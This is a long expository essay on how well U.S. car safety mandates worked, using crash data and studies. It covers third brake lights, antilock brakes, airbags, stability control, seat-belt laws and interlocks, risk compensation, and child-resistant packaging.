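Mortimer blamed the research behind the rule, arguing that there was little evidence for mounting the lamp high, that the rule overrode an engineering standard on the brightness of high-mounted signals, and that there was no valid theory of how drivers behave. Mortimer knew this field well and had written a 1979 report, cited by Reilly and colleagues, for the government's test of deceleration signals.

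The complaint about theory is more useful for explaining why high-mounted lamps did so well in the trials and so much worse afterward than the first two, which could explain only why the lamp isn't better. Researchers had suggested that the lamp worked because it was near the following driver's line of sight, because nobody could confuse it with a turn signal, or because it formed an eye-catching triangle with the other two brake lamps. A benefit from its position should last, but a benefit from catching the eye might fade. The trials measured the total benefit, not how much came from each source.

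A better theory might also have made 35% look suspicious. Lee, Wierwille and Klauer (2002), in *Enhanced Rear Lighting And Signaling Systems*, reviewed crash studies and interviewed police officers, and found that inattention and distraction were the most common causes of rear-end crashes. A brake light can't help a driver who is looking somewhere else entirely, though it can attract the attention of one whose gaze has only wandered.

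NHTSA had suspected that the effect might not last, and warned in the evaluation plan it published with the rule in 1983 that the lamp's effectiveness could change as more cars had it.

### Why a 4% reduction was enough

The lamp was cheap, and rear impacts are common. Kahane and Hertz estimated its lifetime cost at $13.60 per vehicle in 1994 dollars: $11.81 for the lamp, $1.16 for extra fuel and $0.63 for replacement bulbs. With about 15 million cars and light trucks sold each year, the total was $206 million a year.

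Crashes caused about $52.1 billion in property damage in 1994, and crashes involving rear impacts accounted for about 29% of it. If every car and light truck had the lamp, the annual saving would be

0.0433 × 0.2901 × $52.1 billion ≈ $655 million

The lamp would cover its cost through avoided property damage alone even if it prevented only 1.4% of rear impacts. Kahane and Hertz estimated that it would also prevent 58,000 to 70,000 injuries a year. The lamp had little or no effect on deaths. Kahane (2015) explains in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* that in most fatal rear impacts the struck vehicle wasn't slowing down, so the lamp wasn't on.

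NHTSA's 1983 forecast makes the lamp's record harder to judge. The agency assumed a 33% reduction in rear impacts, about eight times the long-term effect. But its other assumptions were cautious, such as no benefit in rural crashes and a smaller effect in crashes that caused injuries, so it predicted only 40,000 fewer injuries and $434 million less damage a year. If the $434 million was in 1982 dollars, like the forecast's cost estimates, it comes to about $670 million in 1994 dollars, almost the same as the later estimate.

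The match is partly luck, and the later estimate includes light trucks, which the forecast did not. Still, the lamp's benefits were roughly as predicted, even though its percentage effect fell far short of the forecast. NHTSA also underestimated the cost, which it had expected to be $6.34 to $10.37 per car in 1994 dollars. The carmakers' early airbag estimates, by contrast, had been too high.

### Antilock brakes

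Tests of antilock brakes measured how well a car stopped, and regulators had to infer the effect on crashes. The system detects when a wheel has locked, then releases and reapplies its brake many times a second so the driver can keep steering.

NHTSA tested cars with antilock brakes on and off, on straight and curved paths and several surfaces. Kahane's 2015 review calls the results impressive. Antilock brakes nearly eliminated sideways rotation, and on most surfaces, especially wet ones, they stopped the car in a shorter distance than a trained test driver could without them. The main exception was gravel, where the stopping distance was 28% longer than with locked wheels. These results suggested that antilock brakes would reduce collisions with vehicles and pedestrians and keep more cars from running off the road.

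NHTSA considered requiring the system on passenger vehicles during the 1990s but deferred the decision. Carmakers were already installing it, and between 1994 and 2001 about 60 to 65% of new cars had it. This gave researchers years of crash data without a mandate.

Early studies in the United States and Sweden found that cars with antilock brakes had significantly more fatal crashes in which they ran off the road. One hypothesis was that drivers released the brake pedal when the system made it vibrate. Safety groups ran a campaign in the mid-1990s telling drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer", and studies published from 2000 to 2002 found a smaller increase in these crashes. Another possible explanation is risk compensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks.

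NHTSA's larger evaluation in 2009, which Kahane summarizes, used data from 1995 to 2007. For cars, it found:

| Type of crash | All police-reported crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 6% fewer | 1% fewer, not significant |
| Running off the road | 1% more, not significant | 9% more |
| At-fault collisions with other vehicles | 17% fewer | 4% fewer, not significant |
| Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | no separate estimate | 13% fewer |

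Antilock brakes prevented many crashes but had no clear effect on total deaths. The track tests accurately showed how the brakes worked, but they couldn't show how millions of untrained drivers would use them or whether the brakes would prevent more fatal crashes than they caused. Antilock brakes eventually reached all new cars through the stability control requirement, because the systems that met it could also perform antilock braking.

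### What a trial can and cannot predict

Three trials indicated that the third brake light would halve braking crashes, so chance is unlikely to explain their error. But each trial put the lamp on a small number of vehicles, and repeating that design couldn't show what would happen when every vehicle had one. A better test would have put the lamp on most cars in a few towns and compared those towns with others. Even then, researchers would have had to wait for drivers to get used to the lamp.

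A trial can compare designs more reliably than it can predict their eventual benefit. If a flashing lamp is no better than a steady one while both are new, there is little reason to pay for flashing. But a trial can also favor the most novel design, whose advantage may fade the most.

Field trials can also miss small effects. Judging by Kahane and Hertz's comparison of sample sizes, the lamp's field trials had only about a hundred rear impacts among cars with the lamp. A trial with two equal groups would need roughly 8,000 rear impacts in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 4.3%, the lamp's long-term effect. A trial of practical size would probably have missed this effect, even though it was large enough to justify the rule. Deaths are much rarer than rear impacts, so a trial is even less likely to show whether a device saves lives.

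Regulators can partly protect themselves by calculating how wrong a trial could be before the mandate stops being worthwhile. The third brake light would have paid for itself in avoided damage even if the assumed reduction of 33% had been 24 times too high. If a device with the same long-term effect had cost more than about $43 per vehicle, avoided damage alone would not have covered its cost, and the injuries it prevented would have had to make up the difference.

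## What crash records show about required car safety equipment

Once enough cars have a safety device, crash records can show whether it saves lives. Field trials are usually too small to show this. NHTSA's file of fatal crashes in the United States goes back to 1975. Since that year, the agency has published 82 evaluations of safety equipment, and Kahane's 2015 review combines their results. The review covers 26 federal standards and estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012.

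### How Kahane counted lives saved

Prevented deaths can't be observed, so Kahane inferred their number from the deaths that occurred. Kahane illustrates the method with 1,000 unbelted drivers who die in frontal collisions in cars with 1960 equipment. Energy-absorbing steering columns, which give way in a crash, reduce these deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Lap and shoulder belts, if everyone wears them, reduce the remaining deaths by 42%, to 510. Airbags then reduce them by 25.3%, to 381. Together the three devices save 619 lives.

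The model does the same calculation backward. It might start with 381 recorded deaths in cars that had all three devices. It then estimates 510 deaths without the airbags, 879 without the airbags or belts, and 1,000 without the airbags, belts or steering columns.

The order in which devices are added changes how much credit each one gets, but not the total. With the same percentages, adding airbags first and steering columns last would credit airbags with 253 of the 619 lives saved instead of 129, and steering columns with 52 instead of 121. This is partly why NHTSA has two estimates for seat belts in 2012. Kahane's model credits them with saving 15,485 lives. The agency's official figure is 12,174, the number of additional people who would have died in the same cars if nobody had buckled up.

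Kahane calls one step in the estimate of 613,501 lives saved "a leap of faith", because nobody can identify the particular people a device saved. Jensen reported for FairWarning that NHTSA has also acknowledged that no database could produce exact counts. The estimate also assumes that people would have driven just as much and in the same way without the equipment. Under that assumption, deaths of vehicle occupants in Kahane's model rise above 61,000 a year, but Kahane notes that the public might then have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing. The true number of lives saved could therefore be well below the estimate.

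Safety technology accounts for roughly half of the long-term improvement in road safety. Occupant deaths per mile traveled fell by 81% from 1960 to 2012. Kahane attributes a 56% reduction in risk to vehicle technology, including greater use of belts, and a 57% reduction to everything else, such as better roads, better medicine and a smaller share of young drivers. Together, these reductions leave about 19% of the original risk (0.44 × 0.43 ≈ 0.19). Most of the improvement from other causes came between 1965 and 1975, while most of the improvement from vehicles came after 1984.

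### Which devices prevented deaths

Kahane's summary table gives results for 41 kinds of equipment, leaving aside an entry on airbag switches and another on sitting in the back seat. Thirty of them reduced deaths in at least some kinds of crash. The other 11 had no statistically significant overall effect on deaths:

- rear-wheel and four-wheel antilock brakes
- side marker lamps, third brake lights, daytime running lights and amber rear turn signals
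- head restraints
- two types of safety windshield
- locks for folding seat backs
- the fuel-system standard of the 1970s

The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* counted 31 technologies that reduce deaths, but the number depends on how they are grouped. The table has separate entries for six uses or types of seat belt, three generations of frontal airbag, four arrangements of side airbag and two kinds of antilock brakes. If each of these groups counts once, 20 devices reduced deaths and 10 had no clear effect.

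Some of the 10 were still worth having. NHTSA estimated that side marker lamps would prevent 93,000 injuries a year once every vehicle had them, and fixed head restraints in cars would prevent 85,000. But daytime running lights had no significant effect on injuries either. The agency never checked amber turn signals against fatal-crash data. It assumed they had no effect on deaths because other lamps had little effect.

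A two-in-three success rate sounds encouraging for mandates, but the table leaves out any device that never reached production.

The benefits were also very uneven. Kahane's estimates for 2012 were:

| Equipment | Lives saved in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Seat belts | 15,485 |
| Frontal airbags | 2,930 |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 2,407 |
| Side-impact protection, including side airbags | 1,512 |
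| Electronic stability control | 1,362 |
| Safer instrument panels and interior padding | 1,350 |
| Stronger door locks, latches and hinges | 1,127 |
| Everything else | about 1,450 |
| **Total** | **27,621** |

### How much credit the mandates deserve

Kahane counted the lives each technology saved, whether or not a law required it, so the total is an upper limit on what the mandates achieved. Carmakers generally strengthened their door locks in the 1960s to meet industry standards, which the government later incorporated into its own. No federal standard required the devices that tighten a seat belt at the start of a crash and then limit its force on the chest. Belted people in the front seats of cars and minivans with these devices had about a 13% lower risk of death than belted people in the front seats of those without them.

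A later NHTSA study, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), examined the costs and benefits of the federal standards from 1968 to 2019. NHTSA's announcement of the research, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credited the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths. Collision Repair's *Half-Century Study* adds that they prevented 49 million nonfatal injuries and damage to 65 million vehicles. To get from Kahane's total to the new one in seven years, the standards would have had to save about 35,000 lives a year, compared with 27,621 in 2012. More driving and the spread of newer equipment could explain part of the increase, and revised estimates for earlier years may explain the rest.

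Safety ratings may deserve credit for some of the lives attributed to required equipment. When NHTSA began publishing crash-test results for 1979 models, it tested cars at 35 miles per hour, 5 more than its standards required. Carmakers responded by adjusting belts, seats and steering columns. Belted drivers of 1983–86 models then had a 20% lower risk of death in head-on collisions with other cars than drivers of 1979–82 models. No major new rules on frontal crashes took effect in that period, so Kahane could attribute the improvement to the tests. Later ratings coincided with new devices, and Kahane didn't estimate a separate benefit for them because that would have counted some lives twice. Global NCAP's *IIHS crash testing saves 50,000 lives since launch* reports that the insurers' institute now credits its crash tests with saving nearly 50,000 lives. Adding that figure to NHTSA's total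 would probably count some of the same people twice.

#### Seat belts and the laws on wearing them

Seat belts accounted for 56% of the lives saved by car safety technology in 2012 and 54% of those saved since 1960, but they were in cars for years before they had much effect. All safety technology together saved about 4,000 to 4,500 lives a year from 1978 to 1983, while belt use temporarily declined. States then began requiring people to buckle up, and the number of lives saved each year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988. This was the steepest rise on record, and it came mostly from people using equipment they already had.

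The requirement to install belts made this increase possible, so it is hard to divide the credit between that requirement and the laws on wearing belts. The installation requirement saved some lives on its own, but laws on wearing belts would have been useless without it. Other equipment protects people without their having to do anything. Excluding frontal airbags, such equipment saved about 231,000 lives between 1960 and 2012.

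### What NHTSA expected from airbags

In 1974, NHTSA predicted that frontal airbags would reduce an unbelted person's risk of death by 32% and save 9,000 lives a year. In 1977 it raised the first figure to 40% and kept the second. Evans (2004), in *Airbag benefits, airbag costs*, compared these predictions with other estimates:

| Estimate | Year | Reduction in risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors, prediction | 1973 | 18% |
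| NHTSA, prediction | 1977 | 40% |
| NHTSA, prediction | 1984 | 20–40% |
| NHTSA, measured for drivers | 2001 | 12% (14% if unbelted) |
| Cummings and colleagues, measured for drivers | 2002 | 8% (9% if unbelted) |

The predictions were for unbelted people, so the fairest comparison is between NHTSA's 40% and the 9 to 14% that researchers later measured for unbelted drivers. General Motors' prediction was also too high, but much closer. The company had asked four engineers to review the records of 706 deaths and judge whether an airbag would have prevented each one. As Evans points out, this method assumed that an airbag would never kill anyone who would otherwise have lived.

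NHTSA's early forecasts relied on crash tests. Airbags protected dummies in 35-mile-per-hour crashes into a barrier, so the agency assumed that they would prevent nearly all deaths in real frontal crashes up to that severity, whatever the cause of death. In 1984, two of its analysts separately reviewed about 800 deaths of unbelted people in front seats and concluded that an airbag would probably not have helped in 72 to 77% of cases. Many of these people had hit the side of the interior or been thrown from the car, and others had died in fires or crushed cars. By these estimates, airbags could reduce deaths by 28% at most. The agency lowered the bottom of its forecast range to 20%, or 4,570 lives saved a year.

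Many cars of the early 1990s had an airbag for the driver but none for the front passenger, so NHTSA measured the real effect of airbags by comparing deaths in the two seats. In cars with no airbags, 22,535 drivers and 24,168 front passengers died, a ratio of 0.93. In cars with only a driver's airbag, 3,654 drivers and 4,420 front passengers died, a ratio of 0.83. The driver's risk of death relative to the passenger's was 11% lower with the airbag. A second method, which compared deaths in frontal crashes with deaths in other crashes, gave a 13% reduction. NHTSA averaged the two to get 12%.

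Airbags worked well in the crashes they were designed for. They reduced drivers' deaths by 29% when the main impact was directly from the front, but by only 6% when it was well off to one side, and had no effect in rollovers or rear impacts. The early forecasts were wrong mainly about how many deaths airbags could possibly prevent.

Airbags fell further short of the forecast in lives saved than in percentage terms. By 2012, more than nine in ten vehicles had at least a driver's airbag, and NHTSA's official estimate was that airbags saved 2,213 lives that year. The forecast of 9,000 was made when few people wore belts. A belt alone reduces the risk of death in a car by 45%, an airbag alone by 14%, and the two together by 51%. Of 100 unbelted drivers who would die without an airbag, airbags would save 14. If all 100 had worn belts, 55 would still have died without airbags, and airbags would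 have saved about six of them. Part of the shortfall therefore occurred because more people wore belts.

### Crashes missing from the data

NHTSA's file includes only fatal crashes. This can make a good device look worse than it is, because when the device saves the only person who would have died, the crash never enters the file.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose two cars collide, each with only a driver. An unbelted driver has a 20% chance of dying and a belt cuts this to 10%. The driver of the other car has a 20% chance of dying in either case, and the two outcomes are independent. With 1,000 crashes involving an unbelted driver and 1,000 involving a belted one, the results would be:

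| Crashes included | Unbelted drivers who die | Belted drivers who die | Apparent benefit of the belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 50% |
| Crashes in which anyone dies | 200 of 360 (56%) | 100 of 280 (36%) | 36% |
| Crashes in which the other driver dies | 40 of 200 (20%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 50% |

*Sample Selection in the Estimation of Air Bag and Seat Belt Effectiveness* (Levitt and Porter, 1999) proposed the solution in the last row, which is to use only crashes in which someone in the other car died. Those crashes are in the file whether or not the belt works, so this restriction removes the bias as long as belted and unbelted drivers in them face equally severe impacts after adjusting for other differences.

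Levitt and Porter applied the method to two-vehicle crashes from 1994 to 1997. They found that seat belts reduced the risk of death by about 60%, compared with the usual estimate of 45 to 50%. Airbags reduced it by 16% in direct frontal crashes and about 9% overall. When they applied the usual comparison of frontal with other crashes to their own data, their estimate for airbags in direct frontal crashes rose from 16% to 42%.

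The paper attributes this difference to who owned the cars. People with airbags tended to be more careful drivers, who are more likely to be hit than to hit someone else. Such drivers have fewer frontal crashes with or without airbags, but the usual method counts this as a benefit of the airbags.

This criticism applies to one of NHTSA's two methods. The other, which compares drivers with their own passengers, largely avoids the problem because both people were in the same crash. It also uses only counts of deaths, all of which the file is meant to include, so survivors missing from the file don't distort it much. That comparison gave 11%, close to Levitt and Porter's 9% and the 8% that Cummings and colleagues found. Three fairly different approaches therefore give a reduction of roughly a tenth for airbags.

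The higher estimate for belts is less certain. Crashes that kill someone in the other vehicle are more often head-on, and the surviving vehicle is often heavier, so Levitt and Porter caution that their results may not apply to all crashes. Some of the data are also poor. Police reports sometimes recorded an airbag in fewer than half the cars of a model that always had one, so Levitt and Porter had to correct the records by make and model.

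All these methods measure a person's chance of surviving a crash, so they can't detect whether drivers with more protection crash more often.

### People killed by airbags

An airbag has to inflate within about a twentieth of a second, before the person reaches it. Early airbags could burst out at 200 miles per hour or more, endangering anyone within a few inches. Babies in rear-facing seats were always that close if they rode in front. Unbelted children slid forward when the driver braked, and short drivers sat near the steering wheel.

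By January 2009, NHTSA had confirmed that airbags had killed 191 children in relatively low-speed crashes, including 29 babies in rear-facing seats. It had also confirmed that airbags had killed 92 adult drivers. Evans reports that 58 of the 77 drivers confirmed killed by the end of 2002 were women, and 28 of those women were no taller than five feet two inches.

Statistical evidence agrees closely with these investigations. The first generation of mass-market airbags raised the risk of death for front-seat passengers aged 12 and under by 22%. For babies in rear-facing seats, the risk in frontal crashes was about five and a half times as high as with no airbag. From these figures, Kahane calculated that the airbags caused a net increase of 172 child deaths between 1993 and 2008, compared with the 171 deaths that investigators had confirmed.

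NHTSA's compliance test encouraged forceful airbags. It required cars to protect an unbelted dummy in a 30-mile-per-hour crash into a barrier, which made sense in the early 1980s, when fewer than 20% of people wore belts. By the mid-1990s most people did, but airbags still had to stop a person who didn't.

In March 1997, the agency allowed carmakers to use a gentler test. Suppliers reduced the peak pressure of airbags by 13% on average, and nearly all 1999 models had the new design. Between 1998 and 2003, the rate of confirmed child deaths per registered vehicle was 83% lower with redesigned airbags than with the older ones. Adults, on average, had no detectable loss of protection. The ratio of deaths in frontal crashes to other deaths among drivers was 1.293 before the change and 1.291 after it.

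Between 2003 and 2006, NHTSA phased in a requirement for "advanced" airbags, most of which use a weight sensor to switch off when a child is in the seat. By 2009, investigators had found no child killed by one in a low-speed crash. They may have missed some, since such deaths had become rare and police may have stopped reporting them. A broader count of children killed in front seats in frontal crashes showed about the same rate with advanced airbags as with the 1998–99 design, so most of the improvement probably came before advanced airbags. Parents also helped by moving children to the back seat.

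#### Switches in pickup trucks

Many pickups have no back seat suitable for a child, so from 1995 NHTSA allowed carmakers to install a switch that turned off the passenger's airbag. The switch worked, and 98% of drivers in a 2000 survey knew they had one, but they often set it wrongly. The airbag was on for 14% of babies, 26% of children aged 1 to 6 and 70% of those aged 11 or 12. It was off for 15% of adults aged 20 to 59 and for more than half of passengers aged 70 or older, who would have benefited from it.

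Kahane estimated that by 2012 the on-off switches for passenger airbags in pickups had saved 22 children, while 114 adults had died because their airbag was off. The switches may still have been worthwhile, because without them passenger airbags might not have been feasible in pickups until several years later, and those airbags saved an estimated 453 adults. But a sensor is clearly better because it needs no decision from the driver.

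### Whether airbags were worth the cost

Airbags fell well short of their predicted benefits, but they could still have been worth buying. *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates* (Thompson, Segui‐Gomez and Graham, 2002) tested the official analysis behind the 1984 airbag rule. The 1984 benefit model no longer gave valid results when run with 1997 data. The paper then ran a newer cost-effectiveness model, once with the 1984 assumptions and again with the 1997 data. Airbags looked like a worse investment with the 1997 data.

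Thompson and colleagues identified three main errors in NHTSA's 1984 figures, all of which made airbags look better. The agency had overestimated how well airbags worked and how many people would be killed or injured without them, and it had underestimated how many would wear belts. The researchers still concluded that airbags were "a reasonable investment in safety".

Evans disagreed. For 2003, Evans estimated the following annual costs and benefits of the airbags then on American roads, in billions of dollars:

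| | Driver airbags | Passenger airbags |
|---|---|---|
| Value of deaths and injuries prevented | 1.60 | 0.34 |
| Cost of replacing airbags after they inflate | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Purchase cost, spread over ten years | 3.00 | 2.42 |

On these figures, passenger airbags didn't even repay the cost of replacing them. But the result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is the value of preventing a death, which Evans set at just under $1 million by estimating the economic cost of a death, mostly lost work. With everything else unchanged, driver airbags would break even at about $2.1 million per death and passenger airbags at about $8.5 million. At $5 million per death, only the driver's airbag would be worth its cost.

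Evans also assumed, based on noisy data, that airbags slightly increased minor and moderate injuries. If they instead reduced injuries of every severity by 10%, the annual benefit of driver airbags would rise from $1.6 billion to $6.46 billion. Evans acknowledged that the costs, including interest on the purchase price, might then be similar to the benefits.

In a rougher calculation, Levitt and Porter estimated that airbags cost $1.6 million per life saved, ignoring injuries, compared with $30,000 for seat belts. So there is little dispute that belts were a far better investment. Driver airbags are a reasonable investment if one puts a fairly high value on preventing a death, but the case for passenger airbags is weaker.

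Evans also raised an ethical objection that a cost comparison cannot settle. If airbags reduce deaths by 10%, that is a net figure, the people they save minus the people they kill. Those saved are more likely to be large young men, and those killed short women. Evans argued that a medical treatment with this pattern would raise serious ethical questions. Later redesigns reduced the problem, at least for children, but only after airbags were already in millions of cars.

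### Stability control

Electronic stability control had a much larger effect on the crashes it was meant to prevent. NHTSA compared the last three model years of each vehicle without the system to the first three with it. To allow for differences in how much people drove them, it used a control group of crashes that stability control shouldn't affect, those in which another driver was at fault on a dry road. For cars, the fatal-crash records contained:

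| | Fatal rollovers | Control-group crashes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without stability control | 353 | 1,437 | 0.246 |
| With stability control | 98 | 986 | 0.099 |

Electronic stability control reduced fatal rollovers in which overturning was the first harmful event by 60% for cars and 74% for light trucks and vans. It reduced other fatal single-vehicle crashes, excluding those that killed pedestrians or cyclists, by 31% for cars and 45% for light trucks and vans. Fatal collisions with other vehicles in which the driver was at fault fell by 16% for both groups. The system had no significant effect on fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. Engineers would expect this pattern, since the system helps only when a vehicle is starting to skid.

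The estimates for stability control also held up as it spread from luxury cars to ordinary ones. NHTSA's 2011 analysis found a 56% reduction in fatal rollovers for cars, close to the later estimate of 60%. The estimates showed no sign of the steep decline that followed the third brake light's early trials. One likely reason is that stability control acts on the car itself, without needing to catch anyone's attention. Unlike antilock brakes, it also works without the driver pressing the brake pedal.

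NHTSA had better evidence for requiring stability control than it had for requiring airbags. Carmakers had sold stability control for about ten years before the agency required it in 2007, so the agency could rely on data from real crashes instead of tests with dummies and barriers. Because the technology was already on sale, only part of its benefit is due to the mandate.

In 2012, only about a fifth of the vehicles on the road had stability control, while more than nine-tenths had frontal airbags. Yet by Kahane's estimate, stability control saved nearly half as many lives as frontal airbags did that year. Its benefits have grown as older vehicles have left the road. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) estimates that it saved 896 vehicle occupants in 2011 and 1,949 in 2015.

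## How people respond to required safety devices

People can undo the benefit of a working safety device by taking more risks, disabling it or never using it. Extra risk-taking has to be shown with separate evidence, because the crash-record studies behind most estimates of lives saved can't detect it.

### Peltzman's argument

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that federal car safety standards had not reduced road deaths. According to the economics website Econlib, the standards of the late 1960s required seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20% higher without this equipment.

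Peltzman reasoned that a safer car makes a crash less harmful to its driver, who may then accept more risk to save time. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, calls this a "demand for risk". If drivers go faster as a result, pedestrians face more danger, and the car's safety devices don't protect them.

To test the idea, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to American death rates from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the share of young drivers. He then projected the rates for 1966 to 1972, when the new standards were taking effect. The actual total was close to the projection. Fewer car occupants died than the model predicted, but more pedestrians did, and there were more nonfatal accidents. A comparison of states did not show the same saving of occupants' lives. *Regulation of Automobile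 Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), a version of the work for a think tank, stated the conclusion more cautiously, calling the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

Drivers would have to change their driving a great deal to offset the benefit of a safety device completely. Suppose that 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 people outside cars die each year, and that new equipment cuts an occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 20%. If nobody drives differently, total deaths fall from 40,000 to 33,000. Deaths would return to 40,000 only if crashes of every kind increased by 21%, which would kill about 1,060 more people outside cars.

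Peltzman's result depended on projecting seven years ahead from a model of earlier trends. *Evaluating the Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (Graham and Garber, 1984) reanalyzed the data and found that the result changed with the form of the model. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also used national trends and found some offsetting behavior, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. In 1972, many cars on the road still predated the standards and few people wore their seat belts, so drivers had less protection to compensate for than the list of required equipment suggests.

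### A test with seat-belt laws

State laws on wearing seat belts offered a better test, because states passed them at different times. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, using belt-use rates from roadside observers. They looked separately at deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Belts can't protect these people, so belt use could affect their deaths only by changing how people drive.

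At first the data seemed to support Peltzman, because death rates were higher where more people wore belts. But people may be more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore compared each state with itself over time, and then used only the changes in belt use that resulted from the laws. For a 10% rise in belt use, the three methods gave these changes in deaths per mile driven:

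| Method | Car occupants | People outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison across states | 1.1% more | 1.6% more |
| Each state compared with itself | 0.5% fewer | 1.2% fewer |
| Only changes in belt use due to the laws | 1.3% fewer | 0.4% fewer, not significant |

Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of riskier driving, but their results don't rule it out. Another version of their model, which measures belt use in percentage points, estimates that belts cause about 13 extra deaths outside cars for every 100 occupants they save. The margin of error runs from 13 fewer deaths to 40 extra deaths, treating the number of occupants saved as exact.

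One of Cohen and Einav's results gives some support to Peltzman's view. Primary enforcement laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, were associated with about 9% more deaths among people outside cars. The association disappeared in a different version of the model, and Cohen and Einav suspected an unidentified cause other than belts. Even if the laws did cause these deaths, they would offset only about a fifth of the occupant lives the laws saved.

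Anderson and colleagues reproduced the original estimates for occupants and added 22 years of data in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2023). They found 5 to 9% fewer occupant deaths under primary enforcement in the updated data, according to FORRT's entry *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* in a list of replication studies.

People can also blame risk compensation when the real problem is a bad forecast. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government expected 5,536. They attributed the gap to the government's calculation, which used the rate of belt use among drivers in fatal crashes instead of the national rate from roadside surveys.

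The evidence suggests that drivers' responses to seat belts offset at most a modest fraction of the benefit, and possibly none of it. A complete offset is very unlikely. Other devices could differ, since drivers can respond only to protection they notice, and few people know what kind of steering column their car has.

### Child-resistant caps and the "lulling effect"

In 1972, federal regulators required child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that the caps had lulled parents into carelessness. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, he found no downward shift in poisoning rates for products with the new caps. Some parents left the caps off, and poisonings rose for related products without them.

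The Wichita Liberty blog post *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous* reproduces the main numbers from Viscusi's earlier paper on the subject. Painkiller poisonings rose from 1.1 per 1,000 children under five in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980. Increased sales explained part of the rise, but Viscusi attributed 47% of it to an unexplained upward shift that began in 1972. On that basis, the rule caused about 3,500 additional poisonings a year. The blog post mistakenly calls these deaths, which greatly overstates the harm Viscusi claimed.

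Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), reached the opposite conclusion about prescription drugs. In *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs* (1996), he modeled deaths of children under five from 1964 to 1992, adjusting for changes in how many drugs people took and for the general decline in accidental child deaths. He estimated that child-resistant packaging had reduced the death rate by 45%, or 1.4 deaths per million children a year, which comes to about 460 children over the period. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* gives a staff estimate of about 700 children saved when aspirin is included.

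Viscusi counted poisonings, most of which children survive, while Rodgers counted deaths. A cap that slows a child down might prevent deaths by reducing the number of pills swallowed, even if the number of poisonings stays almost the same. Rodgers also had 12 more years of data. But a study of deaths from prescription drugs can't detect parents becoming careless with other products, which was the most surprising part of Viscusi's argument.

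Researchers also disagree about what would have happened without child-resistant caps. Aspirin poisonings reported to poison control centers fell by 65% after the packaging law, and CDC figures show that deaths among children under five fell from 58 in 1970 to 18 in 1978. Child poisonings were already falling, so the caps should not be credited with the whole decline. Viscusi looked for a break in the trend and found none, but a trend fitted to a few earlier years is an unreliable guide to what would have happened without the law. Viscusi also conceded that he could not separate the rule's effect from other changes in behavior in the 1970s. The evidence that caps prevented deaths is stronger than the evidence that they caused poisonings elsewhere.

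Still, Viscusi was right that people defeat child-resistant packaging. A study of 4,496 calls to five poison centers in Arizona, Florida and Georgia in 2017 examined how children had reached medicine. In 51.5% of the cases involving prescription drugs, an adult had already taken the medicine out of its child-resistant container, according to Pharmacy Times. CNN (2020) reports that adults did this because the containers were hard to open. The containers may still work when people use them. If well under half of households keep pills outside their original containers but account for about half of these cases, the containers are probably protecting children in the other homes.

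### The seat-belt interlock

Drivers did much the same to the seat-belt interlock, which prevented a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. NHTSA had first tried a gentler approach. From January 1972, most new cars had a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. Drivers silenced the buzzer by buckling the belt behind the seat or knotting it. The agency required the interlock from August 1973 as a stopgap until airbags were ready. It was harder to defeat because a sensor checked that each person sat down before pulling out or fastening the belt.

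NHTSA did little testing before it required seat belt interlocks. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one earlier study that the agency had funded, a trial in rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, 49 to 51% in cars with buzzers and 56% in cars with the interlock. The interlock was not significantly better than the buzzers, and about a third of drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

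Westefeld and Phillips (1975), in *Safety Belt Interlock System*, observed belt use in 19 cities and interviewed 2,226 drivers of 1974 models. A third said someone had disabled their car's interlock, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% got around it at least sometimes by buckling the belt behind their back, hooking it to the door or starting the engine before sitting down.

The interlock nevertheless raised belt use a great deal. In the last two months of 1974, observers recorded:

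| | 1974 models, with interlock | 1973 models, with buzzer | Models before 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lap and shoulder belt | 41% | 5% | 5% |
| Lap belt only | 10% | 23% | 11% |
| No belt | 49% | 72% | 84% |

The interlock accounts for only part of the increase in shoulder-belt use, because 1974 models also had a new one-piece belt that joined the lap and shoulder straps. Use of any type of belt was 23 percentage points higher in 1974 models than in 1973 models. Cohen and Einav later estimated that belt laws with primary enforcement raised use by about 22 points.

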